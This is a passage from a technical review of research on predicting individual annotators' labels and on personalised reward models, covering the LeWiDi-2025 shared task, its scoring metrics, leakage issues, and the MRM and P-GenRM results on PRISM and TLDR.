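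The conflict with *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023), by Eve Fleisig, Rediet Abebe and Dan Klein, is harder to explain. As Orlikowski and colleagues summarise it, demographics improved predictions of individual ratings over a text-only baseline in that study, while identifiers made them worse. They suggest the dataset or the model's architecture could be responsible. The number of labels per person is another plausible factor. A model has to learn what each identifier means from that person's labels alone, but it can learn about a demographic group from the labels of all its members. With few labels per person, an identifier may add mostly noise. Consistent with this, Sarumi and colleagues found larger gains from annotator vectors on datasets with more labels per annotator.

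There may also be little for a model to learn from demographics. Orlikowski and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier, in which annotators' characteristics explained less than 10% of the variance in labels on several datasets, including three of the five in DeMo. Effects tend to be stronger when the texts concern the annotators' own groups, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments, but most texts in a general sample of tweets or emails don't.

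### When profiles help with new people

Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, looked for conditions that could explain the mixed results. They used two datasets. In the first, a hate-speech dataset with 11,143 annotators, both the comments and the annotators in the test set were new. In the second, the offensiveness data from DeMo reduced to two labels, only the comments were new, because holding out annotators as well would have left too few labels.

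The table shows how many points of ROC AUC, out of 100, each fine-tuned model gained from using profiles with the text instead of the text alone. "Selective" versions use the profile mainly when the text-only prediction is uncertain.

| Model | Hate speech: new comments and new annotators | Offensiveness: new comments, known annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.60 | +7.53 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +0.49 | +2.43 |
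| ToxDect-RoBERTa | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| BERTweet | +0.15 | +2.39 |
| ToxDect-RoBERTa, selective | +0.16 | +2.27 |
| BERTweet, selective | +0.32 | +4.16 |

Except for the small loss with ToxDect-RoBERTa, the gains are several times larger when the annotators are known, as we would expect if profiles work as identifiers. Another explanation, from Cai and Zafarani, is that the offensiveness data contain only 1,050 training comments, chosen because people disagree about them, so a text-only model does poorly and profiles have more room to improve predictions. Both explanations may be partly right, but the two datasets differ in too many ways to tell how much each contributes.

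The 7.5-point gain is also partly due to a weak baseline. Qwen's score rose from 61.4 to 69.0, but BERTweet reached 71.6 using the text alone.

A comparison by Cai and Zafarani on the offensiveness data doesn't fit the DeMo results, in which identifiers did much better than profiles on the same comments. Cai and Zafarani trained Deng and colleagues' embedding model once, apparently, with annotator identifiers and once with demographic attributes instead. The attributes scored slightly higher, at 72.3 compared with 71.5. Their encoder was smaller, and they reduced the five possible ratings to two, which removes much of what an identifier can convey about how a person uses the scale. Either difference could matter, which supports the suggestion that the conflict with Fleisig and colleagues comes from the data and the model.

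Cai and Zafarani then randomly split the hate-speech data 1,400 times, always testing on new comments and new annotators, and trained a simple classifier on each split. The gain from profiles tended to be larger when annotators disagreed less on the training comments (a correlation of −0.32 between disagreement and gain) and more on the test comments (0.26). It also tended to be larger when the training set was larger and included more of the test profiles. Together, these properties explained 19% of the variation in the gain.

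In one favourable division, real profiles raised the AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffled profiles lowered it by 0.2 points. The annotators were new, so the model couldn't have used the profiles as identifiers and must have learned something about demographic groups. The gain shrank when Cai and Zafarani fine-tuned BERTweet, a better text model, on the same division. It scored 78.0 from the text alone and 78.2 with profiles. These data do seem to contain demographic patterns that apply to new people, but using them improves predictions much less than using a better text model.

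### What people write about themselves

Four attributes are a thin description of a person, and a richer one might work better. Henderson and colleagues, in their study of the Reddit forum on interpersonal conflicts, gave the model comments that annotators had written elsewhere on the forum. They used search patterns to find personal statements and sorted them into demographics, experiences, attitudes and relationships. For each post, the model received up to five of the annotator's comments from one category, chosen for their similarity to the post. The table shows accuracy and macro-F1 on new posts and for new annotators:

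| Annotator's comments given to the model | New posts: accuracy | New posts: F1 | New annotators: accuracy | New annotators: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.0 | 56.0 | – | – |
| All | 65.9 | 55.9 | – | – |
| Five at random | 67.1 | 58.1 | – | – |
| Demographics | 67.4 | 58.6 | 85.4 | 82.5 |
| Attitudes | 66.1 | 57.4 | 85.5 | 82.5 |
| Experiences | 66.7 | 56.1 | 85.4 | 82.6 |
| Relationships | 67.8 | 56.0 | 85.5 | 82.6 |
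| Five most similar, any category | 71.4 | 62.6 | – | – |

On new posts, demographic statements had the highest F1 of the four categories, but it was only half a point above that of five random comments. This category was also much broader than a profile in DeMo, because it included almost anything that followed "I am", such as being happily married. Choosing the most similar comments from everything the person had written made a clear difference, and 75% of those comments belonged to none of the four categories.

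These comments may help mostly by showing how the person judges similar conflicts, rather than how they describe themselves. Many comments on the forum begin with a verdict on somebody else's conflict, and the examples that Henderson and colleagues print still contain these verdicts. Five comments on similar conflicts can therefore give the model five of the person's own labels on similar items. If so, the gain over a model without comments is closer to few-shot adaptation than to learning from a profile.

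For new annotators, the type of personal statement hardly mattered. All 14 types, including ten categories formed by an algorithm, scored between 85.3% and 85.6%. Most of that accuracy comes from the leak described in the first section. Henderson and colleagues report no score on this split for a model without comments, so we can't calculate how much the statements added. They also don't report one for the five most similar comments, so it is unclear whether the input that worked best on new posts would help with new annotators.

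## A shared task that scored individual labels and label spreads: LeWiDi, 2025

The studies described so far each used their own test data, baseline and score, which makes their results hard to compare. In a shared task, the organisers fix all of these and teams compete to predict the same hidden labels. The 2025 edition of one such task, Learning with Disagreements (LeWiDi), scored predictions of individual labels separately from predictions of label spreads. Systems sometimes ranked differently on the two scores. On the irony dataset, only the winning system predicted individual labels significantly better than a baseline that does not use the text.

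### Four datasets and two tasks

The first edition, in 2021, combined six datasets of text and images, of which only one, on humour, was about a subjective question. The second edition covered only subjective text tasks, such as detecting hate speech and misogyny. In their report on it, *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), the organisers wrote that researchers still needed to think about how to evaluate models when people often disagree, and about whether modelling individual annotators is useful. For the third edition, described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, they chose four datasets:

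| Dataset | What annotators judge | Possible labels | Items | Annotators | Labels | Training labels per annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | How sarcastic a reply is | 1 to 6 | 7,036 | 872 | 31,984 | 29 |
| Irony | Whether a reply on Reddit or Twitter is ironic | Yes or no | 18,778 | 506 | 94,342 | 120 |
| Paraphrase | How far two questions mean the same thing | −5 to 5 | 500 | 4 | 2,000 | 400 |
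| Inference | Whether a passage implies a statement, contradicts it or does neither | One or more of three | 500 | 4 | 1,933 | About 360 |

The irony data cover nine languages. In the paraphrase and inference data, the annotators also wrote a short explanation for each label.

The organisers tested teams on held-out items, with 3,756 for irony, 704 for sarcasm and only 50 each for paraphrase and inference. In Task A, teams predicted the spread of labels on each item. In Task B, they predicted the label each annotator gave. Fifteen teams submitted predictions, and nine described their systems in papers.

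### How the organisers scored predictions

For yes-or-no labels, the Task B score is the error rate, which is the share of an item's annotators whose label the model gets wrong. For ratings, it is the normalised absolute distance,

(1/a) × Σ |t_k − p_k| / s

where a is the number of annotators, t_k the rating that annotator k gave, p_k the predicted rating and s the length of the scale, which is 5 for sarcasm and 10 for paraphrase.

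One paraphrase item pairs "Have you seen an alien craft?" with "Have you ever seen an alien?" The four annotators rated it −1, −3, 5 and 4. Suppose a model predicts −3, −1, 4 and 5 for them. Its predictions are off by 2, 2, 1 and 1 points, so the distance is 6 / (4 × 10) = 0.15. But the predicted spread is exactly right, so the model gets a perfect score of 0 on Task A.

Both Task B scores are averaged over items, not pooled across labels or averaged over annotators. Irony items have between 2 and 21 labels, so a label on an item with 2 labels counts about ten times as much as a label on an item with 21.

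The inference score treats each of the three possible labels as a separate yes-or-no decision. If someone chose only "implies" and the model predicts only "contradicts", two of the three decisions are wrong. So when people choose one label each, an error rate of 0.124 means that about 19% of the predicted labels are wrong.

The organisers provided two baselines, one random and one based on the most frequent label, and kept them simple so as not to discourage teams. According to *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025* (Nguyen and Dang, 2025), the second baseline predicts each annotator's own most frequent label in Task B and the average training spread in Task A. The organisers describe it less specifically, but the irony scores support this account of Task A. A baseline that predicted a unanimous "not ironic" for every item would have a Manhattan distance of about twice its error rate, or 0.63, but the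 actual score was 0.518.

The shared task had no text-only baseline, so the leaderboard shows how well each system predicts individual annotators' labels, but not how much of its success depends on information about the annotators.

### Why they dropped cross-entropy

Earlier editions scored predicted spreads by cross-entropy. The organisers replaced it after Giulia Rizzi and colleagues reported in 2024 that it had several counterintuitive properties. Rizzi and colleagues found the Manhattan and Euclidean distances more suitable for yes-or-no labels, but noted that the scores they examined had limitations with more than two classes. The 2025 edition used the Manhattan distance for irony and inference, and the Wasserstein distance for the two rating scales.

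Cross-entropy can score a perfect prediction worse than an imperfect one on a different item, because the lowest possible score for an item is the entropy of its annotators' labels (the entropy floor). A perfect prediction for an item that splits annotators 50/50 scores 0.693, which is worse than the 0.511 for giving 60% to the label that every annotator chose on another item. The Manhattan distances for these two predictions are 0 and 0.8.

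Cross-entropy is also awkward for a system that predicts one label per annotator and then counts the labels. A label it predicts for nobody gets a probability of zero, which can make the score infinite. Researchers can replace the zeros with a small probability, but the score then depends on the value they choose.

The new distances have their own drawback, which is that they can favour a wrong prediction over the true spread when each item has few labels. Suppose that 90% of people would call a reply "not ironic" and that five of them label it. All five would say "not ironic" 59% of the time. A model that predicts the true 90/10 spread would have an average Manhattan distance of 0.236 from the observed labels, while one that predicts 100/0 would be closer, at 0.200. Cross-entropy would on average favour the true spread.

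This probably affected what teams submitted. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, raised a related objection about the paraphrase data, where four labels fall on an 11-point scale. They said strict distances may unfairly penalise models that predict smoother and arguably more plausible spreads. Sorensen and Choi (2025) describe the winning system in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*. They tried several ways of turning its probabilities into a spread and kept whichever scored best on the development data. For sarcasm and inference, they mixed the model's probabilities with its single best guesses, which makes the predicted spread more concentrated.

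### Individual labels: a small gain on irony

Opt-ICL is a 12-billion-parameter language model that reads some of an annotator's past labels before predicting a new one. DeMeVa gave GPT-4o ten past labels per annotator and did not train it further. The twinhter team fine-tuned small BERT-type models that combine the text with data about the annotator. In *McMaster at LeWiDi-2025*, Sanghani, Azadi and colleagues (2025) also combine the text with demographic data.

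These are the Task B scores of the teams that described their systems. Lower is better:

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| DeMeVa | 0.172 | 0.300 | 0.134 | 0.228 |
| twinhter | 0.228 | 0.319 | 0.080 | 0.124 |
| McMaster | 0.213 | 0.311 | 0.199 | 0.343 |
| BoN Appetit | 0.231 | 0.414 | 0.228 | 0.272 |
| NLP-ResTeam | 0.291 | 0.326 | 0.418 | 0.345 |
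| LPI-RIT | 0.331 | 0.324 | 0.437 | – |
| Most frequent label | 0.239 | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.345 |
| Random label | 0.352 | 0.499 | 0.367 | 0.497 |

The organisers ranked systems by their average place on the four datasets. Opt-ICL won, and the most-frequent-label baseline came fifth out of 11 entries.

On irony, Opt-ICL made 2.7 fewer errors per 100 labels than this baseline. DeMeVa and McMaster also had lower error rates than the baseline, but the organisers counted them as tied with it because a Wilcoxon signed-rank test showed no clear difference. This test checks whether one system tends to have smaller errors than another on the same items.

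Irony may be harder than sarcasm to predict from a short exchange. The organisers suggest that the large number of annotators made irony hard, but the sarcasm data have more annotators, with fewer labels each, and Opt-ICL still reduced the baseline's error there by about a third, from 1.2 points on the six-point scale to 0.8. In one irony item, someone recalls when a silver rupee was a day's salary, and the reply is "How old are you?" More than half the annotators called the reply ironic. Ignatev and colleagues use it as an example of items that look straightforward, where language models often wrongly predict that everyone will agree.

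The two datasets with four annotators each seem to show much larger gains. The lowest errors were 0.080 for paraphrase and 0.124 for inference, compared with 0.362 and 0.345 for the most-frequent-label baseline. With hundreds of training labels per person, a model can learn a lot about how each person uses the scale. In the paraphrase data, one annotator chose 0 far more often than the others. DeMeVa's models tended to reproduce this pattern, and they never predicted 0 for the two people who rarely used it.

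The paraphrase baseline is also weak, hardly better than random guessing, because the most frequent rating can be a poor guess when the score depends on how far the prediction is from the actual rating. If an annotator rates four of ten pairs −5 and the other six −1, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, always predicting −5 is off by 3.9 points on average, while always predicting 0 is off by 3.1. Sorensen and Choi therefore submitted the median of the model's predicted ratings instead of the most likely one.

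### Explanations that give away the label

The twinhter results on paraphrase and inference have another problem, because it seems very likely that twinhter's input included each annotator's explanation of the label it had to predict. Nguyen and Dang write that they appended the annotator's own explanation to the text on these two datasets. They describe this as the input format for the whole dataset and make no exception for test items. The organisers list explanations among the extra information released with each item, and they say that they released the test data without labels.

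A model that reads such explanations can often recover the ratings without having learned anything about the annotators. One paraphrase item pairs a question about what new employees should know before their first day at Exact Sciences with the same question about Garmin. An annotator rated the pair −1 and wrote, "The companies are different." The same person rated a pair about everyday heroes and life under Nazi rule −5, with an explanation that describes two unrelated topics. In practice, an explanation is not available before the person has made the judgement.

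Opt-ICL didn't have this advantage, because its prompts explained an annotator's past labels but not the test label. DeMeVa apparently also used explanations only in its examples, and they reduced GPT-4o's Task B errors by just 0.01 to 0.02. The organisers' report treats all three systems as evidence that explanations help, without distinguishing explanations of past labels from those of the test label.

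Among systems that apparently didn't see the test explanations, Opt-ICL scored best on paraphrase (0.119) and DeMeVa scored best on inference (0.228). Opt-ICL's improvement over the baseline was 86% of twinhter's, and DeMeVa's was 53%, so the explanations may account for nearly half of twinhter's gain on inference. These percentages are rough because each test set has only about 200 labels.

### Predicting the spread without knowing the people

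Most systems did better than the baseline on Task A. For irony, seven of the nine submissions beat it, although two of the seven had identical scores and probably came from the same team. The table gives Wasserstein distances for sarcasm and paraphrase and Manhattan distances for irony and inference:

| System | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-ICL | 0.746 | 0.422 | 1.200 | 0.449 |
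| DeMeVa | 0.792 | 0.469 | 1.120 | 0.382 |
| twinhter | 0.835 | 0.447 | 0.983 | 0.233 |
| McMaster | 0.803 | 0.439 | 1.605 | 0.638 |
| BoN Appetit | 0.928 | 0.466 | 1.797 | 0.356 |
| PromotionGo | – | 0.428 | – | – |
| Uncertain (Mis)Takes | – | – | – | 0.308 |
| NLP-ResTeam | 1.393 | 0.551 | 3.136 | 1.000 |
| LPI-RIT | 1.451 | 0.540 | 3.715 | – |
| Average training spread | 1.170 | 0.518 | 3.231 | 0.595 |
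| Random | 1.543 | 0.687 | 3.350 | 0.676 |

The three best systems overall each modelled individual annotators and combined the results into a label spread. The organisers take this as a sign that understanding annotators' behaviour improves predictions in general. But PromotionGo tied with Opt-ICL for first place on irony without using information about annotators. It trained several multilingual models directly on the Manhattan distance, with extra data from paraphrasing and translation, and averaged their predictions. It ranked only seventh overall because teams received the random baseline's score on any dataset they skipped.

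On sarcasm, Ignatev and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small text encoder, to predict spreads from the text alone. Its Wasserstein distance was 0.80, nearly the same as the 0.792 that DeMeVa got by predicting each annotator separately with GPT-4o. The text-only version of twinhter also beat the version with annotator data here, at 0.835 compared with 0.86. The leaderboard score matches the text-only version.

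A system can also predict spreads fairly well while predicting individual labels badly. BoN Appetit scored 0.466 on irony spreads, clearly better than the baseline's 0.518, but its error rate on individual irony labels was 0.414, much worse than the baseline's 0.316. DeMeVa, by contrast, tied for second place on individual irony labels but only for sixth on the spreads.

### Past labels helped more than demographics

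Sorensen and Choi tested which parts of Opt-ICL mattered. For each prediction, the prompt contains the annotator's demographic data, as many of their past labels as fit into 3,000 tokens, and the new item. This left room for 16 past labels on average for irony, 29 for sarcasm, 35 for paraphrase and 29 for inference. They also trained the model in two stages. The first used more than 40 other datasets, many with variation between people, and the second used the training data of the dataset in question. The Task B scores were as follows:

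| Version | Sarcasm | Irony | Paraphrase | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.156 | 0.289 | 0.119 | 0.270 |
| No demographics | 0.156 | 0.295 | 0.122 | 0.268 |
| Only one past label | 0.185 | 0.305 | 0.216 | 0.321 |
| No training on the dataset itself | 0.191 | 0.316 | 0.123 | 0.257 |
| Neither training stage | 0.192 | 0.336 | 0.129 | 0.243 |
| Neither stage, 27 billion parameters | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.120 | 0.246 |

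Reducing the past labels to one increased the error on every dataset. Removing demographics made a significant difference only on the irony dataset, and that difference was small. The version with one past label is the closest to a text-only baseline in the competition, so the comparison is good evidence that past labels helped predict individuals. Sorensen and Choi didn't retrain the model for this test, which might exaggerate the increase in error. But the model was trained to predict every label in a sequence, including the first few, so its training included some short histories.

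The paraphrase prompts also included the annotator's identifier. The model had trained on 400 labels from each of these four annotators, yet its error rose from 0.119 to 0.216 when the prompt contained only one of those labels. Apparently the model made much better use of labels in the prompt than of what it had learned about the annotator in training.

It is less clear what models learned from the past labels. DeMeVa compared choosing ten labeled items similar to the new one with choosing ten that roughly preserved the person's mix of labels. If people's reactions to particular content mattered most, similar items should have been more useful. With GPT-4o, similar items reduced the error on irony from 0.300 to 0.294 but made little difference elsewhere. This is consistent with models learning mostly how a person uses the labels. However, the similarity method selects items on similar topics,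 and two replies on the same topic may differ in whatever makes a person find them ironic.

Sanghani and colleagues report that combining demographic variables improved their predictions on all four datasets, although a single variable sometimes worked best. This may be compatible with Opt-ICL's results. McMaster's model had no past labels in its input, and all the test annotators were known, so their profiles could have partly served to identify them. The irony data have nine pieces of information per person, which would make many profiles unique.

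### Rankings that change with the metric

For NLP-ResTeam, Sarumi, Welch and Braun (2025), in *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025*, compared five ways of representing annotators with otherwise identical models. They concluded that the best method depends heavily on the metric. The table gives their results for individual irony labels. "Label history" is a representation computed from the items to which the annotator gave each label, and higher is better for F1 and ROC AUC:

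| Representation | Test error | Development error | F1 | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | 0.322 | 0.323 | 32.5 | 52.7 |
| Demographic profile | 0.322 | 0.330 | 34.6 | 60.4 |
| Label history | 0.323 | 0.324 | 38.0 | 60.2 |
| Label history and identifier | 0.336 | 0.324 | 36.8 | 60.6 |
| Label history and profile | 0.353 | 0.318 | 39.1 | 61.8 |

The combination of label history and profile has the best F1 and ROC AUC but the highest test error. It also has the lowest error on the development data, so its ranking by error fell from first to last between the development and test data. This suggests that the differences between these models are partly due to chance. The change of metric could also help explain why the combination does well on F1 but poorly on test error, since about two thirds of the labels are "not ironic" and F1 penalizes models that rarely predict irony more than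 the error rate does. On the test data, all five models had a higher error than the most-frequent-label baseline.

The inference results appear to contain a mistake. The same numbers are reported as development error (0.705 for four of the models and 0.695 for label history) and as F1 scores (70.5 and 69.5), so one of the two metric names must be wrong. Label history seems best by error rate and worst by F1 only because of this duplication. The leaderboard results of BoN Appetit and DeMeVa are more convincing evidence that rankings depend on what is scored.

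### Annotators the models had not trained on

The organisers acknowledge that all the test annotators also appeared in the training and development data. The competition therefore didn't directly test how well systems predict new people's labels, which the organisers think is likely to be critical in real applications.

Some of the results are still informative about new annotators. DeMeVa's language models and the versions of Opt-ICL with neither training stage were not trained on the competition's data, so every annotator was effectively new and had supplied only a few labels. The test items were new too, which makes this few-shot adaptation in the strict sense. The untrained model with 27 billion parameters scored 0.176 on sarcasm and 0.120 on paraphrase, far better than the baseline's 0.239 and 0.362. On irony, it scored 0.312, about the same as the baseline's 0.316. The sarcasm and irony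 datasets date from 2024, so the models' original training data may have included some of the labels, but the paraphrase dataset was unpublished.

These scores don't show how much the newcomers' labels contributed, because no one ran the untrained models without those labels. A model that understands paraphrase well could beat a constant rating even if it knew nothing about the annotator. DeMeVa successfully copied one person's frequent use of 0, which suggests that the labels helped, at least with general habits.

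On the irony dataset, Opt-ICL beat the baseline only when it was trained on that dataset. Sorensen and Choi think this training mainly taught the model how to use past labels, how the average annotator judges and what the items are like. These lessons should all carry over to new annotators. They could test this by removing some annotators from the training data and then putting a few of their labels in the prompt. A newer evaluation framework, *PERSEVAL* (Lo, Casola and colleagues, 2025), may also make such questions easier to study. It scores models on each annotator individually and distinguishes annotators from a system's users.

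## Personalised reward models tested on seen and unseen users, 2026

Chatbots get new users all the time, so studies of personalised reward models usually test how well a model predicts the preferences of people who were absent from training, which LeWiDi did not test. Most use few-shot adaptation, which adjusts the model to each new user from a few of their choices. The results from 2026 are modest. In the comparison that best separates the effect of training on the dataset from the effect of personalisation, training raised accuracy for new users by about five points, and personalisation added only about one more.

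### Many people or many labels

PRISM is the most common source of test data. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people from 75 countries and collected 8,011 live conversations with 21 language models, focused on values and controversial issues. Zhang, Lin and colleagues explain in *P-GenRM* (2026) that participants rated several answers from 1 to 100 at each turn, and that researchers convert these ratings into pairs. Four answers give up to six pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. If a model puts the worst answer first and ranks the other three correctly, this one mistake makes three of the six pairs wrong.

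The Oxford Internet Institute reports that PRISM participants talked to the models live. Two participants would therefore rate the same answers only by coincidence, so almost every item should have a label from just one person. This rules out leakage from other people's labels on the same item, but it also means that researchers can't compute an item's label spread, majority label or agreement between annotators. If a shared model predicts 64% of choices correctly, researchers can't tell from the data how many of its errors come from real differences in taste and how many from careless ratings or a weak model.

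Reddit TLDR has far fewer people than PRISM and far more labels from each. Its annotators read a Reddit post and chose the better of two summaries. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) used both datasets in *One Adapts to Any*. After removing people with little data, they had 1,287 PRISM users with about six conversations each and 40 TLDR users with about 3,750 pairs each. With half of those pairs used for testing, the standard error of one TLDR user's accuracy is about one percentage point, but 40 people are a small sample of human preferences.

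In describing TLDR, they don't say how many pairs more than one annotator judged. Any leak of test pairs into training should be small, though, because they train on at most 3,000 of the roughly 150,000 labels. Even if five people had judged every pair, at most 10% of the test pairs could have appeared in training.

### Adapting to the dataset and to the person

A personalised reward model can outperform a general one without distinguishing between users. Suppose a general model correctly predicts 60% of the choices in a dataset, and a personalised model trained on that dataset predicts 65%. The participants as a group might prefer shorter answers than the people whose choices trained the general model, and learning this shared preference could account for the entire five-point gain.

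To separate the two effects, researchers need a third model, a shared one trained on the same preference data as the personalised one:

adaptation to the dataset = accuracy of the trained shared model − accuracy of the general model

personalisation gain = accuracy of the personalised model − accuracy of the trained shared model

Cai and colleagues report all three accuracies. Their general model is Skywork-Reward, a publicly available reward model with 8 billion parameters. Their own method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), uses Skywork-Reward to turn each prompt and answer into a list of numbers. Two shared functions, φ1 and φ2, compute scores from these numbers, and each user a has two weights:

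r_a(x, y) = w_a1 × φ1(x, y) + w_a2 × φ2(x, y)

If φ1 rewarded detail and φ2 a friendly tone, the weights would express how much the user cares about each. Doubling both weights makes the predictions more confident but doesn't change which answer scores higher. When both weights are positive, the user's predicted choices depend only on the ratio between them, so MRM describes a user's taste with a single number.

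MRM learns its starting weights by treating each training user as new. It takes one step from the shared starting weights to fit 10% of the user's labels, then tests the result on the other 90%. It then adjusts the starting weights and the two functions to improve that result, with more emphasis on users it predicts badly. The weights for a user not seen in training begin at these learned starting weights.

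In the tests, half of the users were seen and half unseen, and each person's data was divided equally into training and test sets. On TLDR, MRM could use only 100 or 150 training pairs per seen user and 50 per unseen user. The table gives accuracy averaged over users, with the standard deviation over 20 random divisions of the users:

| Model | PRISM: seen | PRISM: unseen | TLDR, 100 pairs: seen | TLDR, 100 pairs: unseen | TLDR, 150 pairs: seen | TLDR, 150 pairs: unseen |
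|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, version 1 | 59.5 ± 0.5 | 59.5 ± 0.4 | 62.6 ± 0.8 | 62.6 ± 0.8 | 62.6 ± 0.8 | 62.6 ± 0.8 |
| Trained shared model | 64.3 ± 0.5 | 64.2 ± 0.6 | 67.8 ± 1.1 | 67.8 ± 0.8 | 68.1 ± 1.1 | 68.2 ± 0.8 |
| GPO | 64.2 ± 1.1 | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 68.0 ± 1.1 | 68.0 ± 1.2 | 68.5 ± 1.1 | 68.6 ± 1.2 |
| VPL | 64.6 ± 1.0 | 64.0 ± 1.2 | 67.6 ± 1.1 | 67.7 ± 1.0 | 67.7 ± 1.2 | 67.9 ± 1.0 |
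| PAL | 61.7 ± 1.0 | 61.4 ± 0.8 | 65.8 ± 1.0 | 65.9 ± 1.1 | 66.3 ± 1.2 | 66.7 ± 0.9 |
| LoRe | 63.0 ± 0.9 | 63.1 ± 0.8 | 68.1 ± 1.1 | 68.6 ± 1.2 | 68.5 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 1.1 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 64.3 ± 1.0 | 64.5 ± 1.1 | 68.2 ± 1.3 | 68.0 ± 1.3 | 68.2 ± 1.3 | 68.0 ± 1.3 |
| MRM, version 1 | 64.8 ± 0.4 | 64.9 ± 0.4 | 68.7 ± 1.1 | 69.0 ± 0.8 | 69.0 ± 1.1 | 69.5 ± 0.8 |
| MRM, version 2 | 65.3 ± 0.6 | 65.2 ± 0.5 | 69.6 ± 0.9 | 69.6 ± 0.8 | 69.7 ± 0.8 | 69.8 ± 0.9 |

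The five methods between the shared model and MRM are earlier personalised models. GPO and VPL take the user's past choices as input, PAL treats each person as a mixture of typical users, and SynthesizeMe has a language model write a description of the person. LoRe gives each user weights on shared functions, as MRM does, but without the rehearsal. The next section discusses LoRe further, including a fault in its data preparation.

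For unseen PRISM users, adapting to the dataset raised the score by 4.7 points (59.5 to 64.2), and MRM's personalisation added 0.7 points (64.2 to 64.9). On TLDR with 100 pairs, the gains were 5.2 and 1.2 points. Someone who compared MRM only with the off-the-shelf model would see a 5.4-point gain on PRISM and might credit it all to personalisation. Most of the earlier methods didn't clearly beat the shared model on either dataset, and PAL did worse.

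MRM's gain is averaged over 20 runs, so it probably isn't due to how the users happened to be divided. But all the runs draw on the same people, and a different 40 TLDR annotators might give a different result.

The last row overstates MRM's advantage. Cai and colleagues mark its result as significantly better than the best baseline, but it uses a newer version of Skywork than most of the baselines do. No shared model was trained on the newer version, so MRM's first version is the fairer comparison.

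The small gain over the shared model may not come entirely from personalisation, since MRM also trains the shared parts differently. Cai and colleagues tested MRM with one function instead of two. A positive weight on a single function can't change which answer scores higher, so this version should predict the same choices for everyone. Using two functions improved results only slightly, and adding more brought no noticeable gain. In another test, accuracy for unseen users rose steadily as those users supplied more labels, which suggests that MRM partly adapted to them.

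Every method had almost the same accuracy on seen and unseen users. Deng and colleagues found that predictions were much better for known annotators than for new ones, but their new annotators supplied no labels, whereas the unseen users here did. The small gap is more likely to mean that the models learned little about any user than that they adapted very well to new ones, because personalisation helped only slightly even for seen users.

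### The worst-predicted users

Cai and colleagues also report accuracy for the users with the lowest scores. On PRISM, MRM's accuracy was 37.9% for the lowest-scoring tenth of seen users, 43.4% for the lowest-scoring fifth and 52.8% for the lowest-scoring half.

These users' low scores may be due to chance. If everyone had ten independent test pairs and the model had the same 64.8% chance of getting each one right, the three figures would be about 37.0%, 43.5% and 52.5%. PRISM users have about three test conversations each, and the overlapping pairs from these could well be no more informative than ten independent pairs. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that some people are harder to predict than others.

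The extra emphasis on badly predicted users also barely helped them more than it helped seen users overall. Removing it lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for the worst tenth of seen users and 0.3 points for all seen users, both within one standard deviation.

### P-GenRM: a larger gain from a different kind of model

P-GenRM, a language model from a team at Alibaba, explains its judgement before giving a score. It reads three of the user's earlier choices, writes a description of the person, derives weighted criteria such as helpfulness or depth, and scores the answers against them. The test data come from PersonalRewardBench, which Michael Ryan and colleagues built in 2025 by selecting difficult cases where personalisation seemed useful. It covers 720 PRISM users and 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models.

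Zhang and colleagues trained a shared reward model on the unfiltered data from the same benchmark, so it could adapt to these groups of users. The table gives accuracy with standard errors over five runs, for models built on Llama 3.1 with 8 or 70 billion parameters:

| Model | PRISM, 8B | PRISM, 70B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | Chatbot Arena, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained shared model | 63.27 ± 0.62 | 63.44 ± 0.77 | 67.21 ± 2.07 | 71.12 ± 1.71 |
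| GPO | 57.29 ± 1.06 | 59.16 ± 1.25 | 57.87 ± 2.20 | 58.50 ± 2.37 |
| VPL | 58.25 ± 0.68 | 59.70 ± 1.10 | 58.12 ± 2.64 | 59.02 ± 2.08 |
| PAL | 56.74 ± 1.18 | 57.75 ± 0.83 | 57.31 ± 2.49 | 59.40 ± 2.69 |
| SynthesizeMe, fine-tuned | 62.84 ± 0.85 | 63.74 ± 0.66 | 69.78 ± 1.98 | 72.05 ± 2.24 |
| P-GenRM | 65.32 ± 0.56 | 66.21 ± 0.76 | 72.68 ± 1.85 | 73.42 ± 1.74 |

P-GenRM beat the shared model on PRISM by 2.1 points at the smaller model size and by 2.8 at the larger. GPO and VPL scored five to six points below the shared model at the smaller size, although Cai and colleagues found that both matched it on their version of PRISM. An improvement over earlier personalised models therefore matters little unless the new model also beats a well-trained shared one.

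The shared model had also learned from PRISM, so adaptation to the dataset probably explains little of P-GenRM's 2.1-point lead. But the shared model outputs only a score, while P-GenRM learned from evaluations written by OpenAI's o3 and went through two further stages of training. Some of the lead may therefore come from reasoning about the answers in general. A version of P-GenRM trained the same way without user history would show how much, but the comparisons don't include one.

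The nearest test replaces the user's own preferences with those of eight similar users. This lowered accuracy on PRISM from 65.32% to 57.65%, so the model clearly relies on the information it is given about the user. The lower figure is also well below the accuracy of the shared model, which is given no information about the user, so misleading information must have caused some of the drop.

Zhang and colleagues improved P-GenRM further by averaging several evaluations of the same pair. Accuracy on PRISM reached 68.06% with 16 evaluations based on the user and 8 based on similar users, compared with 67.65% with 32 based on the user alone. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from averaging out random variation in the written judgements rather than from information about similar users.

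A simpler test used a Llama model without further training and varied the facts about PRISM users in its prompt. Demographics raised accuracy from 52.0% to 53.0%, and past choices raised it to 56.2%. Past labels had also helped more than demographics in LeWiDi.

### Why an average over groups isn't an average over people

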